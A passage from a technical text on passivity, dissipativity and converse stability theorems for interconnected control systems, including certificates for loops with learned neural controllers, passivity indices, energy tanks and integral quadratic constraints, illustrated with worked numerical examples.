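Splitting a block produced this certificate, but merging two blocks can also help. Suppose the ring contains three linear lags and a static neural controller whose action has the same sign as its measurement and is at most $\kappa$ times as large. If the controller counts as a fourth subsystem, the limit on $\kappa\gamma_1\gamma_2\gamma_3$ is 4. Arcak shows that the controller and the lag that feeds it together satisfy the same kind of inequality as a single lag, which restores the limit of 8. This requires the controller's response curve to stay fixed over time.

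The secant criterion is exact for lags of equal speed. If one of the three lags is ten times as fast as the other two, the loop is stable up to a gain product of 24.2, but the criterion still guarantees stability only up to 8, because the local inequality does not account for speed.

### Nonlinear rings and branches

The proof does not require linear subsystems. Any subsystem that satisfies $dV/dt\le-y^2+\gamma uy$ can replace a lag, as long as the inequality holds over the subsystem's whole range. Arcak and Sontag (2007), in *A Passivity-Based Stability Criterion for a Class of Interconnected Systems*, show why the whole range matters with a ring of three lags closed by a nonlinear curve. The curve's slope at the equilibrium has a magnitude of 7.5. This is below 8, so small deviations die out, but a simulation that starts somewhat further away settles into a permanent oscillation. The curve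 is steeper elsewhere, so checking the slope only at the equilibrium does not rule out such oscillations.

Arcak and Sontag also extend the criterion to networks with branches. In one of their examples, two loops of four links share their first link. The network passes if the sum of the two loop products is below 4, so it is not enough for each loop to pass separately. In another example, the last protein in a chain of three inhibits the activation of the first. An earlier small-gain estimate had proved stability up to an inhibition strength of 3.9. The secant criterion raises this to 4.35 because it accounts for the signs of the effects. Oscillations begin at about 5.1.

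### Splitting the search for supply rates

So far the engineer has chosen the type of supply rate in advance. A subsystem usually satisfies many supply rates, and the one that its owner finds most natural may not be the one that the network needs. *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM* treats all the coefficients as unknowns and divides the search between the owners and one coordinator. The name refers to the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general method for solving an optimisation problem in separate pieces. Each round has three steps:

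1. The coordinator sends every owner a proposed supply rate, and the owner computes the closest one that the subsystem really satisfies.
2. The coordinator puts the answers into the network LMI. If they pass, the search is over. Otherwise the coordinator computes the closest set of supply rates that would pass.
3. Each owner's remaining disagreement with the coordinator goes into a running total, which shifts the targets for the next round. A disagreement that persists therefore pushes harder each time.

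Separate weights are unnecessary because any positive multiple of a valid supply rate is also valid. The coordinator needs the wiring and the supply rates but no internal models. The owners need models, or some other way to prove that a supply rate holds. *Distributed Learning of Neural Lyapunov Functions for Large-Scale Networked Dissipative Systems* (Jena, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar division of labour, with neural networks as storage functions.

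A test used 100 random networks with skew-symmetric wiring, each made of 50 passive but weakly damped subsystems. A subsystem with a decay rate of 0.01 had a gain of about 50, which is too high for small-gain methods to work. The search was given no information that passivity would work, but it found a certificate for every network in at most 65 rounds. For nonlinear subsystems with polynomial equations, a direct search for the combined storage function became intractable beyond 16 subsystems, or beyond 6 if the equations contained fractions of polynomials. The divided search handled 200 subsystems with such fractions.

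Under a mild condition on the wiring, linear subsystems have suitable supply rates exactly when the network has a Lyapunov function that is a sum of quadratic functions, one per subsystem. In the running example, the function $V$ found above is already the sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the original pair must have suitable supply rates and need not be split into three lags. One choice for the double lag is $u_2y_2+\delta u_2^2$, where $\delta$ is the amount by which the double lag falls short of passivity. Arcak's formula for chains of lags allows any $\delta$ above $k_2/8$. Adding the supply rate of the single lag, $u_1y_1-y_1^2/k_1$, leaves $(\delta-1/k_1)\,y_1^2$, and some permitted $\delta$ makes this negative exactly when $k_1k_2<8$. The owner of the double lag can therefore reach the true limit by disclosing only $\delta$.

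Even with the best constant coefficients, the test can fail to prove a true property. The lags $1/(s+1)$ and $2/(5s+1)$ in negative feedback have a gain of about 0.862 from a disturbance at the first lag's input to its output, but no choice of constant supply rates can prove that this gain is below 1. Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), which can treat slow and fast signals differently, give an upper bound of 0.863.

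### When nobody knows the equilibrium

All the supply rates above measure signals from zero, which assumes that every owner knows the equilibrium and has chosen coordinates that place it at zero. In a real network, the equilibrium depends on all the subsystems and the wiring, so no owner can compute it alone. It also moves when a load changes or a device joins.

For linear subsystems this causes no difficulty, because deviations from any equilibrium obey the same equations as deviations from zero. Nonlinear subsystems are different. Simpson-Porco (2017), in *Equilibrium-Independent Dissipativity with Quadratic Supply Rates*, uses an example that amounts to a damped mass on a nonlinear spring, with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and spring energy $U(x_1)$:

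$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=x_2,\qquad\frac{dx_2}{dt}=-U'(x_1)-x_2+u,\qquad y=x_2 .$$

The mechanical energy $V=\tfrac12x_2^2+U(x_1)$ satisfies $dV/dt=uy-y^2$, so the subsystem is output strictly passive. A constant force $\bar u=U'(\bar x_1)$ holds the mass at a new position $\bar x_1$. Subtracting the constant $U(\bar x_1)$ makes the energy zero there but does not change its derivative, so the supply still contains $u$, whereas a certificate for the new equilibrium must use $u-\bar u$.

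Subtracting the tangent as well solves the problem:

$$V_{\bar x}=\tfrac12x_2^2+U(x_1)-U(\bar x_1)-U'(\bar x_1)(x_1-\bar x_1).$$

Its derivative is $(u-\bar u)\,y-y^2$. The function is also never negative if $U$ is convex, because a convex curve lies above its tangents.

This is equilibrium-independent dissipativity. For every equilibrium $\bar x$ that some constant input $\bar u$ can hold, with output $\bar y$, there must be a storage function $V_{\bar x}$ that is zero at $\bar x$ and satisfies

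$$\frac{dV_{\bar x}}{dt}\le w(u-\bar u,\,y-\bar y).$$

The storage function may depend on the equilibrium, but the supply rate $w$ must be the same for every equilibrium. Deviations from equilibrium satisfy the same interconnection equation, $u-\bar u=M(y-\bar y)$, so the network LMI does not change. If the LMI holds, it covers any equilibrium the network may have, but it does not prove that one exists.

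The extra requirement rules out some subsystems that are passive in the ordinary sense. Simpson-Porco shows that $w(\tilde u-\bar u,\tilde y-\bar y)$ can never be negative for two equilibria of a subsystem that meets the requirement. For passivity, this means that a larger constant input must never produce a smaller constant output. A static controller with the curve $y=ue^{-u^2}$ is passive, because its output always has the same sign as its input, but the curve falls once $u$ exceeds about 0.71. When this controller is in negative feedback with a single lag of gain 3, the equilibrium at zero is stable, as the passivity theorem guarantees. If a constant disturbance moves the equilibrium to $x=1$, the controller's slope there is $-0.37$, and small deviations grow like $e^{0.10t}$. A trained network can easily contain a falling stretch like this. Measuring its response to constant inputs can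 expose the problem, but a rising curve does not prove that a controller with memory is equilibrium-independent passive.

Incremental dissipativity is a stronger alternative that compares any two trajectories, rather than a trajectory and an equilibrium. It suits problems in which all subsystems must converge to a common motion. Simpson-Porco considers it too demanding when the goal is only to reach an equilibrium.

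*Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM* applies the equilibrium-independent version to a line of 20 vehicles. Each vehicle adjusts its speed according to its distance from the vehicles in front and behind. The analyst knows only that every response curve is increasing and covers all values, so an equilibrium exists but the analyst can't compute it. The network test still proves that the gain from a force on the last vehicle to the speed of the first is at most 0.71. A search over linear response curves found a case with a gain of 0.49, so the best possible bound is between 0.49 and 0.71.

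## What must be known about an unknown counterpart

The composition conditions so far need a proven property of every subsystem. An engineer who connects a controller to an opaque counterpart has no such proof for the counterpart, and wants to know the weakest statement about it that would be enough.

### Why a stable counterpart is not enough

Knowing that the counterpart is stable on its own is not enough to guarantee a stable loop. For example, the static, low-gain controller $y_1=0.1\,u_1$ is unstable in negative feedback with the stable counterpart $100/(s+1)^3$. The product of their steady-state gains is 10, above the limit of 8 for three equal lags, so the loop oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 30 per cent per cycle.

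Lowering the controller's gain raises the counterpart gain needed for instability but does not rule instability out. If the controller's gain is $\kappa$, every counterpart $k/(s+1)^3$ with $k$ above $8/\kappa$ destabilizes the loop. The only linear time-invariant controller that is safe with every stable counterpart is one whose output is always zero, because at any frequency where a controller responds, some stable counterpart amplifies and shifts the wave so that it returns unchanged.

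The engineer needs a bound on the unknown counterpart's behaviour at the port, such as a gain bound or passivity. Given such a bound, the small-gain and passivity theorems provide conditions on the controller that are sufficient to guarantee stability. Converse theorems show that these conditions are also necessary for that guarantee if nothing else is known about the counterpart.

### The small-gain converse

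If the counterpart's gain is at most $\alpha$, the small-gain theorem requires the controller's gain to be below $1/\alpha$. Khong and van der Schaft prove that this condition is necessary for systems of the form $\Delta_2G\Delta_1$, where $G$ is linear and time-invariant, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are linear and invertible with a gain of 1. If a single bound on the loop's gain holds for every counterpart with a gain of at most $\alpha$, then the system's gain must be below $1/\alpha$.

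The counterpart $100/(s+1)^3$ has a gain of 100, so the small-gain theorem requires the static controller's gain to stay below 0.01. The true limit with this counterpart is 0.08. But the static counterpart $y_2=-100\,u_2$ also has a gain of 100, and its loop fails when the controller's gain reaches 0.01. An engineer who knows only that the counterpart's gain is 100 can't tell which of the two is in the loop.

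### The passivity converse

Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, proved the first result of this kind for passivity. They showed that, for linear time-invariant systems with a single port, a robot that is stable in contact with every passive environment must itself be passive. Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, explain the proof in terms of phase. A passive linear subsystem shifts a sine wave by at most a quarter of a cycle, so two of them shift it by at most half a cycle, and the wave can't come back in step and stronger. If the robot shifts some wave by more than a quarter of a cycle, either a pure mass or a pure spring will take the total past half a cycle, because each shifts every wave by exactly a quarter of a cycle, in opposite directions. The size of the mass or spring sets the amplification, so some size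 makes the loop unstable.

Khong and van der Schaft extend the converse to several signals per port and to counterparts that may be nonlinear and time-varying. They assume that the given system has finite gain and the form $G+\Delta$, where $G$ is linear and time-invariant and $\Delta$ is linear, passive and possibly time-varying. If a single bound on the loop's gain holds for every output strictly passive counterpart, then the given system must also be output strictly passive. In another version of the theorem, the only disturbance is $d_1$, at the given system's input. A single bound on the gain from $d_1$ to $y_1$ then holds for every passive counterpart with finite gain if and only if the given system is output strictly passive.

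The proof first moves $\Delta$ to the other side of the loop, where it and the passive counterpart together still form a passive subsystem. That leaves $G$. The counterpart receives $y_1$ and returns $d_1-u_1$, so its passivity means that

$$\int y_1\cdot(d_1-u_1)\,dt\;\ge\;0 .$$

The loop is supposed to satisfy $\int|y_1|^2dt\le\gamma^2\int|d_1|^2dt$ with every such counterpart. The second inequality must therefore hold for all signals of $G$ that satisfy the first. A result called the S-procedure lossless theorem turns this implication into a single inequality. It guarantees a number $\mu\ge0$ such that

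$$\int\big(|y_1|^2-\gamma^2|d_1|^2\big)\,dt+\mu\int y_1\cdot(d_1-u_1)\,dt\;\le\;0$$

for all signals of $G$, including those that no passive counterpart could produce. Setting $d_1=0$ leaves $\int|y_1|^2dt\le\mu\int u_1\cdot y_1\,dt$, which is output strict passivity with $\varepsilon=1/\mu$.

The number $\mu$ has the same role as the weights in the composition condition. By the lossless theorem, such weights are necessary as well as sufficient when the condition must cover the whole class of passive counterparts. $G$ has to be linear and time-invariant because the theorem requires that sums, multiples and delayed copies of the system's signals are also signals of the system.

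### Stable with each counterpart, or one bound for all

Khong and Kao (2019), in *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints*, restrict both subsystems to stable linear time-invariant ones. This restriction lets them construct the destabilizing counterpart explicitly and derive exact conditions for two easily confused requirements. One is that the loop is stable with each counterpart separately, and the other is that a single bound on its gain holds for the whole class, with disturbances at both inputs.

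| Counterpart | Requirement on the loop | Exact condition on the given system |
|---|---|---|
| any output strictly passive one | stable with each | passive |
| any passive one | stable with each | output strictly passive |
| any passive one | one gain bound for all | strictly passive |
| any one with gain at most $\alpha$ | one gain bound for all | gain below $1/\alpha$ |

They also correct the 2018 paper's claim that output strict passivity is sufficient for a common bound over all output strictly passive counterparts. A controller that always outputs zero is a counterexample because it is output strictly passive, but the counterpart then responds to $d_2$ alone, and an output strictly passive counterpart can have any gain. The necessity half of the theorem still holds.

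Another of their results shows when one subsystem's surplus of passivity can compensate for the other's deficit. For the double lag, whose deficit is $k_2/8$, a single gain bound holds for all counterparts that are output strictly passive with at least a given $\varepsilon$ if and only if $\varepsilon>k_2/8$. In the running example, where $\varepsilon=1/k_1$, this condition is again $k_1k_2<8$.

### From the theorems to a design rule

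Khong and van der Schaft conclude that making a robot output strictly passive at its port is the only way to guarantee stability with an unknown passive environment. This is correct if the environment could be any passive system. Whether a designer should follow it depends on which passive environments the robot will meet.

Sometimes the counterpart that destabilizes a system is quite ordinary. Hogan and Buerger describe a robot made of two 10 kg masses joined by a spring, with a controller that feeds the measured contact force back to the motor. The robot is stable on its own, but in contact with a spring of stiffness 100 N/m it oscillates with an amplitude that grows like $e^{2.03t}$. A standard algebraic stability test on their equations shows that the robot becomes unstable when the spring is stiffer than about 11 N/m, which is very soft.

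In another of their examples the dangerous object may never turn up. A robot of mass $m$ has friction $b$ and a position controller with proportional gain $K_P$ and integral gain $K_I$. When it holds an object of mass $m_e$, it is stable only if

$$K_I<\frac{bK_P}{m+m_e} .$$

Some mass violates this condition however small $K_I$ is, but with $m=10$, $b=20$, $K_P=100$ and $K_I=20$ in standard units, that mass has to exceed 90 kg. A robot that only handles 5 kg parts is safe, although it is not passive. The same controller could fail in space or under water, where a robot can move large objects because it doesn't have to carry their weight.

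Several researchers have looked for narrower classes of counterpart because requiring passivity limits performance. Buerger (2007) writes in *Relaxing passivity for human-robot interaction* that passivity often limits robots to unacceptable performance, and uses limited knowledge of human dynamics to design a better controller. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) still describe passivity-based design as conservative in *Ultimate Passivity*. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) observe that fast dynamics often destroy the passivity of an otherwise passive system, so they study a "mixed" property that combines passivity with a small gain.

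Khong and Kao's frequency-weighted version of the small-gain theorem shows how narrowing the class of possible counterparts loosens the limit on the controller. Suppose the supplier guarantees that the counterpart never amplifies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by more than $100/(1+\omega^2)^{3/2}$. The controller's amplification must then stay below $(1+\omega^2)^{3/2}/100$, which is still 0.01 for constant signals but about 10 at $\omega=10$. This condition is again necessary as well as sufficient, so relaxing it further requires more information about the counterpart.

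### What the theorems prove about nonlinear learned controllers

*Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) stated the passivity converse for any time-invariant system with finite gain, including nonlinear ones, but the 2018 version is limited to linear systems. The restriction comes from the lossless theorem. The sum of two responses of a nonlinear network is usually not a response of that network, so its signals don't form the kind of set that the proof needs.

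For a static controller with one input and one output, an elementary construction replaces the missing theorem. Suppose a trained network has learned the wrong sign at one point and outputs $-0.05$ for a measurement of 2. Connect it to the passive lag

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-0.025\,x+u_2,\qquad y_2=x .$$

At $x=-2$ the network receives 2 and outputs $-0.05$, which cancels the lag's decay, so the loop stays there instead of returning to zero. A similar lag exists for any input where the network's output has the opposite sign, so a static controller of this kind must be passive to be safe with all passive counterparts.

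A controller with memory is harder to analyze. If it is smooth, it behaves like a linear system for small signals. When this linear approximation is stable but generates energy at some frequency, the linear theorems imply that some passive counterpart makes the equilibrium unstable. They don't cover a controller that loses passivity only for large signals. For that case, Khong and van der Schaft cite a partial result by Stramigioli. It states that if a nonlinear system is not passive, then for any amount of energy there is a passive counterpart that extracts more than that amount from it. The counterpart may differ for each amount, so the result doesn't show that any single loop diverges. Khong and van der Schaft call a full version for systems with internal states "non-trivial".

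One converse in the 2017 paper does hold without linearity. If a loop with disturbances at both inputs is passive, both subsystems must be passive. As in the passivity theorem, the supply from outside equals the sum of the two subsystems' supplies. Suitable disturbances can produce any $u_1$ while holding $u_2$ at zero, which makes subsystem 2's supply zero. If subsystem 1 can generate energy, the loop therefore can too. A loop containing a learned controller that is not passive cannot serve as a passive subsystem in a larger interconnection.

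### Whether a learned counterpart belongs to the class

So far the learned controller has been the given system. If it is the unknown counterpart, the theorems help only if it belongs to the assumed class. In robotics, physics often justifies assuming that the environment is passive, because a workpiece has no motor. Passivity is harder to justify for a learned controller, which usually acts through a powered actuator and can put out more energy than it received. A gain bound is easier to justify because it compares only the sizes of signals, whatever supplies the energy. The actuator's maximum output stops an oscillation from growing forever, but it can't replace either assumption because it doesn't limit the gain for small signals, where the instability starts.

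Adaptation can break passivity even if the controller is passive at every fixed setting. Suppose a controller imitates a spring of 100 N/m, and its counterpart stretches the spring by 0.1 m, which takes 0.5 J. If the controller raises the stiffness to 200 N/m while the spring is stretched, the spring returns 1 J on release. By then lowering the stiffness back to 100 N/m, the controller can repeat the cycle and deliver a net 0.5 J each time.

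The training objective can also favour active (non-passive) behaviour. Robot designers feed back the contact force to make a heavy machine feel light, and a higher feedback gain makes it feel lighter. Hogan and Buerger report that for a robot with one structural vibration, any such gain above 1 makes the robot non-passive. Training that rewards a light feel will tend to push the gain above 1 unless something penalizes gains that high.

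The argument that nobody would build the destabilizing member is also weaker when the counterpart is adaptive. Khong and Kao construct that member from a model of the given system, and a counterpart that learns while connected gets information about the same system through the port. The designer can therefore no longer assume that the counterpart is independent of the given system, although the theorems don't imply that learning will find the destabilizing behaviour.

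The theorems treat a subsystem as a map from its port input to its output, with zero output for zero input. A learned controller may also act on a schedule or on camera images. Actions from a fixed schedule count as disturbances. But if the camera captures the first subsystem, it closes a second feedback loop that bypasses the port, and a bound on the port signals alone doesn't cover that loop.

### Declared, measured or enforced

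If the bound doesn't follow from physics, the engineer can take it from the supplier's declaration, measure it in tests, or enforce it with a device at the port.

A supplier who knows the internal model can prove a bound and disclose only the result, such as how far a subsystem falls short of passivity. The buyer then has to trust that the proof is correct, that it covers the conditions of use, that the delivered product matches the model, and that software updates preserve the property. A formal contract can state these conditions precisely, but the supplier's claim could still be false.

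Tests don't depend on the supplier's word. They can disprove the bound with a single measured violation, but a series of passes doesn't prove it. For example, at a frequency of 10, the counterpart $100/(s+1)^3$ scales a sine wave by about 0.1 and looks harmless. At $\sqrt3$ it amplifies the wave 12.5 times, and it amplifies a constant signal 100 times. Colgate and Hogan's result suggests testing a linear, single-port subsystem by connecting it to every possible spring and mass, but this would take infinitely many experiments. Anyone relying on tests must trust that the untested signals would have given similar results and that the subsystem has not changed since.

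A device at the port, even a simple spring, can enforce a bound whatever the learned controller does. If the force-feedback robot described above touches other springs only through a spring of 10 N/m, the stiffness it encounters never exceeds 10 N/m, which is just below the robot's limit. A software equivalent is the energy tank, a virtual energy store that a controller must draw on before it may inject energy at its port. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) describes energy tanks as an increasingly popular control algorithm.

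With such a device, the engineer no longer has to trust the opaque subsystem, but does have to trust the device's sensors and software, and that no path bypasses the port. Speed also matters. Hogan and Buerger list discrete-time control as one reason a controller that is passive in theory may not be passive in practice. Enforcement also reduces performance. A series spring makes positioning slower or less accurate, and an empty tank blocks energy injection even when the task needs it.

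## Passivity indices and the conservatism of local certificates

Passivity is a yes-or-no property, so the passivity theorem does not distinguish a subsystem that is almost passive from one that is far from it. Passivity indices measure how far a subsystem falls short of passivity.

### Excess and shortage

Suppose a subsystem starts with nothing stored and satisfies

$$\int_0^T u\cdot y\,dt\;\ge\;\nu\int_0^T|u|^2\,dt+\rho\int_0^T|y|^2\,dt$$

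for all inputs and durations. The input index is the largest $\nu$ for which this holds with $\rho=0$, and the output index is the largest $\rho$ for which it holds with $\nu=0$. In the terms of *Recent Advances in Analysis and Design of Cyber-physical Systems using Passivity Indices* (2019), a positive index is an excess of passivity and a negative one a shortage. The inequality can also hold with both numbers non-zero, usually with a trade-off: a larger $\nu$ means a smaller $\rho$.

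For two subsystems in negative feedback without disturbances, the supplies cancel as in the passivity theorem, but the index terms remain:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(V_1+V_2)\;\le\;-(\rho_1+\nu_2)\,|y_1|^2-(\rho_2+\nu_1)\,|y_2|^2 .$$

The signal $y_1$ is both the output of subsystem 1 and the input of subsystem 2, so an excess in $\rho_1$ can compensate for a shortage in $\nu_2$. If both brackets are positive, the loop has finite gain. Ru, Peng and colleagues (2026) state in *Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices* that the loop also returns to equilibrium if the brackets are merely non-negative and each state is observable from its output. This cannot be right as stated, because the pair of integrators that oscillates forever meets the condition with both brackets zero.

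### The running example, step by step

For a stable linear subsystem with one input and one output, the input index is the smallest real part of its frequency response, because a sine wave delivers supply in proportion to that real part. The double lag has the response $k_2/(1+j\omega)^2$, where $j$ is the imaginary unit, and its real part is

$$k_2\,\frac{1-\omega^2}{(1+\omega^2)^2}.$$

This is smallest at $\omega^2=3$, where it equals $-k_2/8$, so the plain passivity theorem certifies nothing. The single lag is output strictly passive with output index $\varepsilon=1/k_1$.

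Now let a disturbance $d_1$ enter at the single lag, so that $u_1=d_1-y_2$ and $u_2=y_1$. Adding the two index inequalities gives

$$\int d_1y_1\,dt=\int(u_1y_1+u_2y_2)\,dt\;\ge\;\Big(\frac1{k_1}-\frac{k_2}8\Big)\int y_1^2\,dt .$$

If $k_1k_2<8$, the bracket is positive and $\|y_1\|$ is at most $\|d_1\|$ divided by the bracket. With $k_1=k_2=2$, the bound on the gain from $d_1$ to $y_1$ is 4, and the actual gain is about 3.5.

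The proof still needs a bound on $y_2$, because the second bracket of the rule is zero here and the inequality therefore has no $y_2^2$ term. The double lag's own gain gives that bound, $\|y_2\|\le k_2\|y_1\|$, since $u_2=y_1$. A disturbance $d_2$ at the double lag adds terms that grow at most in proportion to $\|y_1\|$, and the $\|y_1\|^2$ term on the right still outgrows them. Both outputs then have finite energy whenever the disturbances do, right up to the exact limit of 8.

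Longer chains have a larger shortage of passivity. Arcak's formula for $n$ lags with a combined gain $k$ gives a shortage of $k\cos(\pi/(n+1))^{n+1}$, which is $k/4$ for three lags and about $0.63\,k$ for ten. The index rule loses most of its advantage over small gain as the chain grows.

### Why learned controllers often fall short

A digital controller acts on old information because sampling, computing and moving an actuator all take time. A static gain $\kappa$ with a delay $T$ has a frequency response with real part $\kappa\cos(\omega T)$, which reaches $-\kappa$ at $\omega=\pi/T$. Any delay, however short, therefore lowers the input index from $\kappa$ to $-\kappa$. Shortening the delay only raises the frequency at which the real part first reaches $-\kappa$, which is 500 Hz for a delay of one millisecond.

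Training alone does not correct this, because an ordinary reward has no term for $u\cdot y$ and training covers only some of the inputs. For a static network with one input and one output, the input index is the smallest ratio of output to input. The network that output $-0.05$ for a measurement of 2 therefore has an index of at most $-0.025$. The passive lag that held it away from zero has an output index of 0.025, so the pair is at best on the boundary of the rule.

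In a controller with several channels, cross-coupling can cause a shortage of passivity that does not show up when each channel is tested alone. A controller that maps the measurements $(a,b)$ to $(a+3b,\;b)$ looks passive when an engineer varies one measurement at a time. For the input $u=(1,-1)$ it returns $y=(-2,-1)$, so $u\cdot y=-1$, and the input index is $-0.5$.

Some tasks are incompatible with passivity. Lifting a 5 kg part by one metre takes about 49 J, so a robot that lifts one part after another must keep delivering energy to its load. No training penalty can make the robot passive at its load port and still able to do this task.

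### Passivation and its cost

Passivation adds an element that removes the shortage. A feedforward path adds $\delta u$ to the output and raises the input index by $\delta$, so $\delta=k_2/8$ makes the double lag passive. The double lag alone suppresses fast noise, but the new path passes noise of every frequency with gain $k_2/8$. The counterpart also now reacts to $y+\delta u$ instead of $y$. If $y$ is a measured position, the added term changes the measurement without moving the machine.

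A feedback path that subtracts $\kappa y$ from the input raises the output index by $\kappa$. This can make even some unstable subsystems passive. For example, $dx/dt=x+u$ with $y=x$ has an output index of $-1$, so any $\kappa$ of at least 1 makes it passive. Feedback also reduces the gain: with $\kappa=0.4$, the gain of a lag falls from 10 to 2. No constant feedback can make the double lag passive, because the real part of its inverse response, $(1-\omega^2)/k_2$, has no lower bound, and so it has no output index to raise.

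A series element changes the signal that passes through it. Placing a filter $1/(s+1)$ after the static gain $\kappa$ with a delay of 0.1 reduces the shortage of passivity from $\kappa$ to $0.078\,\kappa$, but the controller responds more slowly and is still not quite passive.

When there are several channels, a scalar index requires the same compensation for all of them. Ru and colleagues replace $\nu$ and $\rho$ with matrices, so that excess and shortage can differ by direction. In one of their examples, coupled feedback of adjustable strength must make a two-channel linear subsystem passive. The subsystem's scalar output index is $-0.1095$, which requires a feedback strength of at least 0.31. Their matrices lower this to 0.28 or 0.27, depending on which of many valid matrices the engineer picks. With uncoupled feedback, the scalar index is already exact and the matrix that gave 0.27 requires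 slightly more feedback than necessary, so no single matrix is best in every direction.

### Where the conservatism comes from

A test is conservative if it rejects interconnections that are stable. *Symmetry Is Almost All You Need* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes conservatism in the description of an uncertain subsystem from conservatism in the method of analysis. For the index rule on linear subsystems, the conservatism comes mostly from the description, because Khong and Kao proved that the rule is exact if it must cover every stable linear counterpart with the stated index.

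The actual counterpart may be far from the worst one in its class. Suppose that, in the earlier loop with one lag ten times as fast as the other two, the fast lag is part of the double lag, which becomes $k_2/((s+1)(0.1s+1))$. Its passivity shortage is $0.0525\,k_2$, at a frequency of 6.7, so the rule certifies stability for $k_1k_2<19.1$, while the true limit is 24.2. At $k_1k_2=19.1$, a counterpart with output index $1/k_1$ can destabilize the loop only if its gain at that frequency is about $0.43\,k_1$. The single lag's gain there is $0.15\,k_1$, but its index doesn't include this information.

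An index also compresses all frequencies into one number. Jane-Soneira, Stomberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Feedback Stability Theorem for Frequency-dependent Compensation*, define indices $\nu(\omega)$ and $\rho(\omega)$ for each frequency and require

$$\nu_1(\omega)+\rho_2(\omega)>0\quad\text{and}\quad\nu_2(\omega)+\rho_1(\omega)>0$$

at every $\omega$. For single-channel subsystems with responses $H_1$ and $H_2$ the reasoning is short. To become unstable, the loop would need $H_1H_2$ to equal some real number $\tau\le-1$ at some frequency. Then $H_1=\tau/H_2$, and the first sum equals $(1+\tau)\rho_2$, which cannot be positive if $\rho_2$ is. If $\rho_2$ is not positive, $\rho_1$ must be, and the second sum gives the same contradiction.

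In their numerical example, both subsystems have two channels and neither is passive. The first has a shortage of passivity only near 0.6 radians per second, where the second has an excess, and the second has a shortage at other frequencies. The frequency-dependent test certifies the loop. For the scalar rule, they sampled 40 index pairs for each subsystem, and none of the 1,600 combinations passed, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that no choice of scalar indices would pass. The theorem covers only linear time-invariant subsystems, whereas the scalar rule also covers nonlinear ones. For a neural controller, the sharper test therefore applies only to small deviations around an operating point.

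Quadratic supply rates fit some nonlinear subsystems poorly. The static controller $y=u^3$ absorbs supply at every non-zero input, yet both its indices are zero, because $u^4$ is too small relative to $u^2$ when $u$ is small and relative to $y^2=u^6$ when $u$ is large. It therefore cannot cover any shortage. If $|u|\le 1$, its output index rises to 1, but using that index requires a proof that the input stays in this range. *Passivity and Passivity Indices of Nonlinear Systems Under Operational Limitations using Approximations* (2019) studies indices that hold under such limits. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lets the coefficients of the supply rate vary with the state, because constant ones can be conservative or intractable for nonlinear plants. Such a supply rate requires access to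 the state, which an opaque subsystem does not provide.

The certified range of gains also depends on where the engineer draws the boundary between controller and plant. Suppose a controller with gain $\kappa$ and a delay of 0.1 drives an actuator $1/(s+1)$, which drives a plant $k_1/(s+1)$. If the actuator counts as part of the plant, gains and indices certify stability only for $\kappa k_1<1$. If it counts as part of the controller, the combined shortage is the $0.078\,\kappa$ computed above, and the rule certifies stability for $\kappa k_1<12.8$. The true limit is 20.7 in both cases. A vendor who supplies the actuator with the controller can therefore offer a certificate that covers a much wider range of gains.

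### Sharper tests and the information they need

Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) let the coefficients of a supply rate depend on frequency. A subsystem with one input and one output satisfies an IQC if

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big(a(\omega)|\hat u|^2+2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(b(\omega)\,\hat u^*\hat y\big)+c(\omega)|\hat y|^2\Big)\,d\omega\;\ge\;0$$

for all inputs of finite energy, where $\hat u$ and $\hat y$ are the Fourier transforms of the port signals and the star means complex conjugation. The functions $a$, $b$ and $c$ form the multiplier. Constant multipliers give back gain bounds, passivity and the indices. The loop is stable if the counterpart strictly satisfies the complementary constraint and the loop stays well-posed as its strength rises from zero to its full value. A supplier must therefore disclose three functions of frequency instead of one number, and someone must find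 a multiplier that suits both sides. Zhang and colleagues call that search a largely open problem. A nonlinear controller makes it harder, because its output contains frequencies that its input did not.

A mixed condition is a simple multiplier that uses passivity in one frequency band and gain in another. For the loop with the faster lag, we can apply the index rule below a frequency of 4.6 and the small-gain condition above it. Below 4.6, the shortage is at most $0.0413\,k_2$. Above 4.6, the two subsystems amplify by at most $0.213\,k_1$ and $0.194\,k_2$. Both conditions then hold for every $k_1k_2$ below 24.2, the true limit.

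| What the owners disclose | Certified limit on $k_1k_2$ |
|---|---|
| whether each subsystem is passive | none |
| the gain of each subsystem | 1 |
| the gains of all three lags, for the secant criterion | 8 |
| one index each, plus a finite gain | 19.1 |
| an index below 4.6 and a gain above it | 24.2 |

The owners have to agree on the switching frequency, and its best value depends on both subsystems. A switching frequency of 4 would give a limit of 18.3, which is worse than with the plain index. Raising the frequency to 5 would give a limit of 21.7.

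Phase conditions bound the shift of a wave but not its amplification. They generalize the phase argument for passivity, which allows each subsystem a shift of up to a quarter of a cycle, by requiring only that the two shifts sum to less than half a cycle. One subsystem may therefore shift the wave by a third of a cycle if the other shifts it by less than a sixth. In the original running example, the shifts at the frequency $\sqrt3$ are exactly a third and a sixth of a cycle. A phase condition below $\sqrt3$ and a gain condition above it, where the amplifications are at most $k_1/2$ and $k_2/4$, again certify every product $k_1k_2$ below 8.

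With several channels, the shift depends on the direction of the input, so the supplier has to bound it over all directions. Zhang and colleagues show that such bounds need not be conservative at a single frequency, because their separation test is both necessary and sufficient for an uncertain matrix with bounded angle, or with bounded angle and gain. This result assumes that the allowed region is symmetric about its own axis. Without that symmetry, the test is generally not necessary. For whole dynamic systems, they prove only that the test is sufficient.

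Scaled relative graphs carry gain and angle over to nonlinear subsystems. Chen, Khong and Sepulchre (2026), in *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems*, take any two inputs and compare the difference $\Delta u$ between them with the difference $\Delta y$ between the outputs. Each pair of inputs gives a point in the complex plane at the distance $\|\Delta y\|/\|\Delta u\|$ from zero, with the angle

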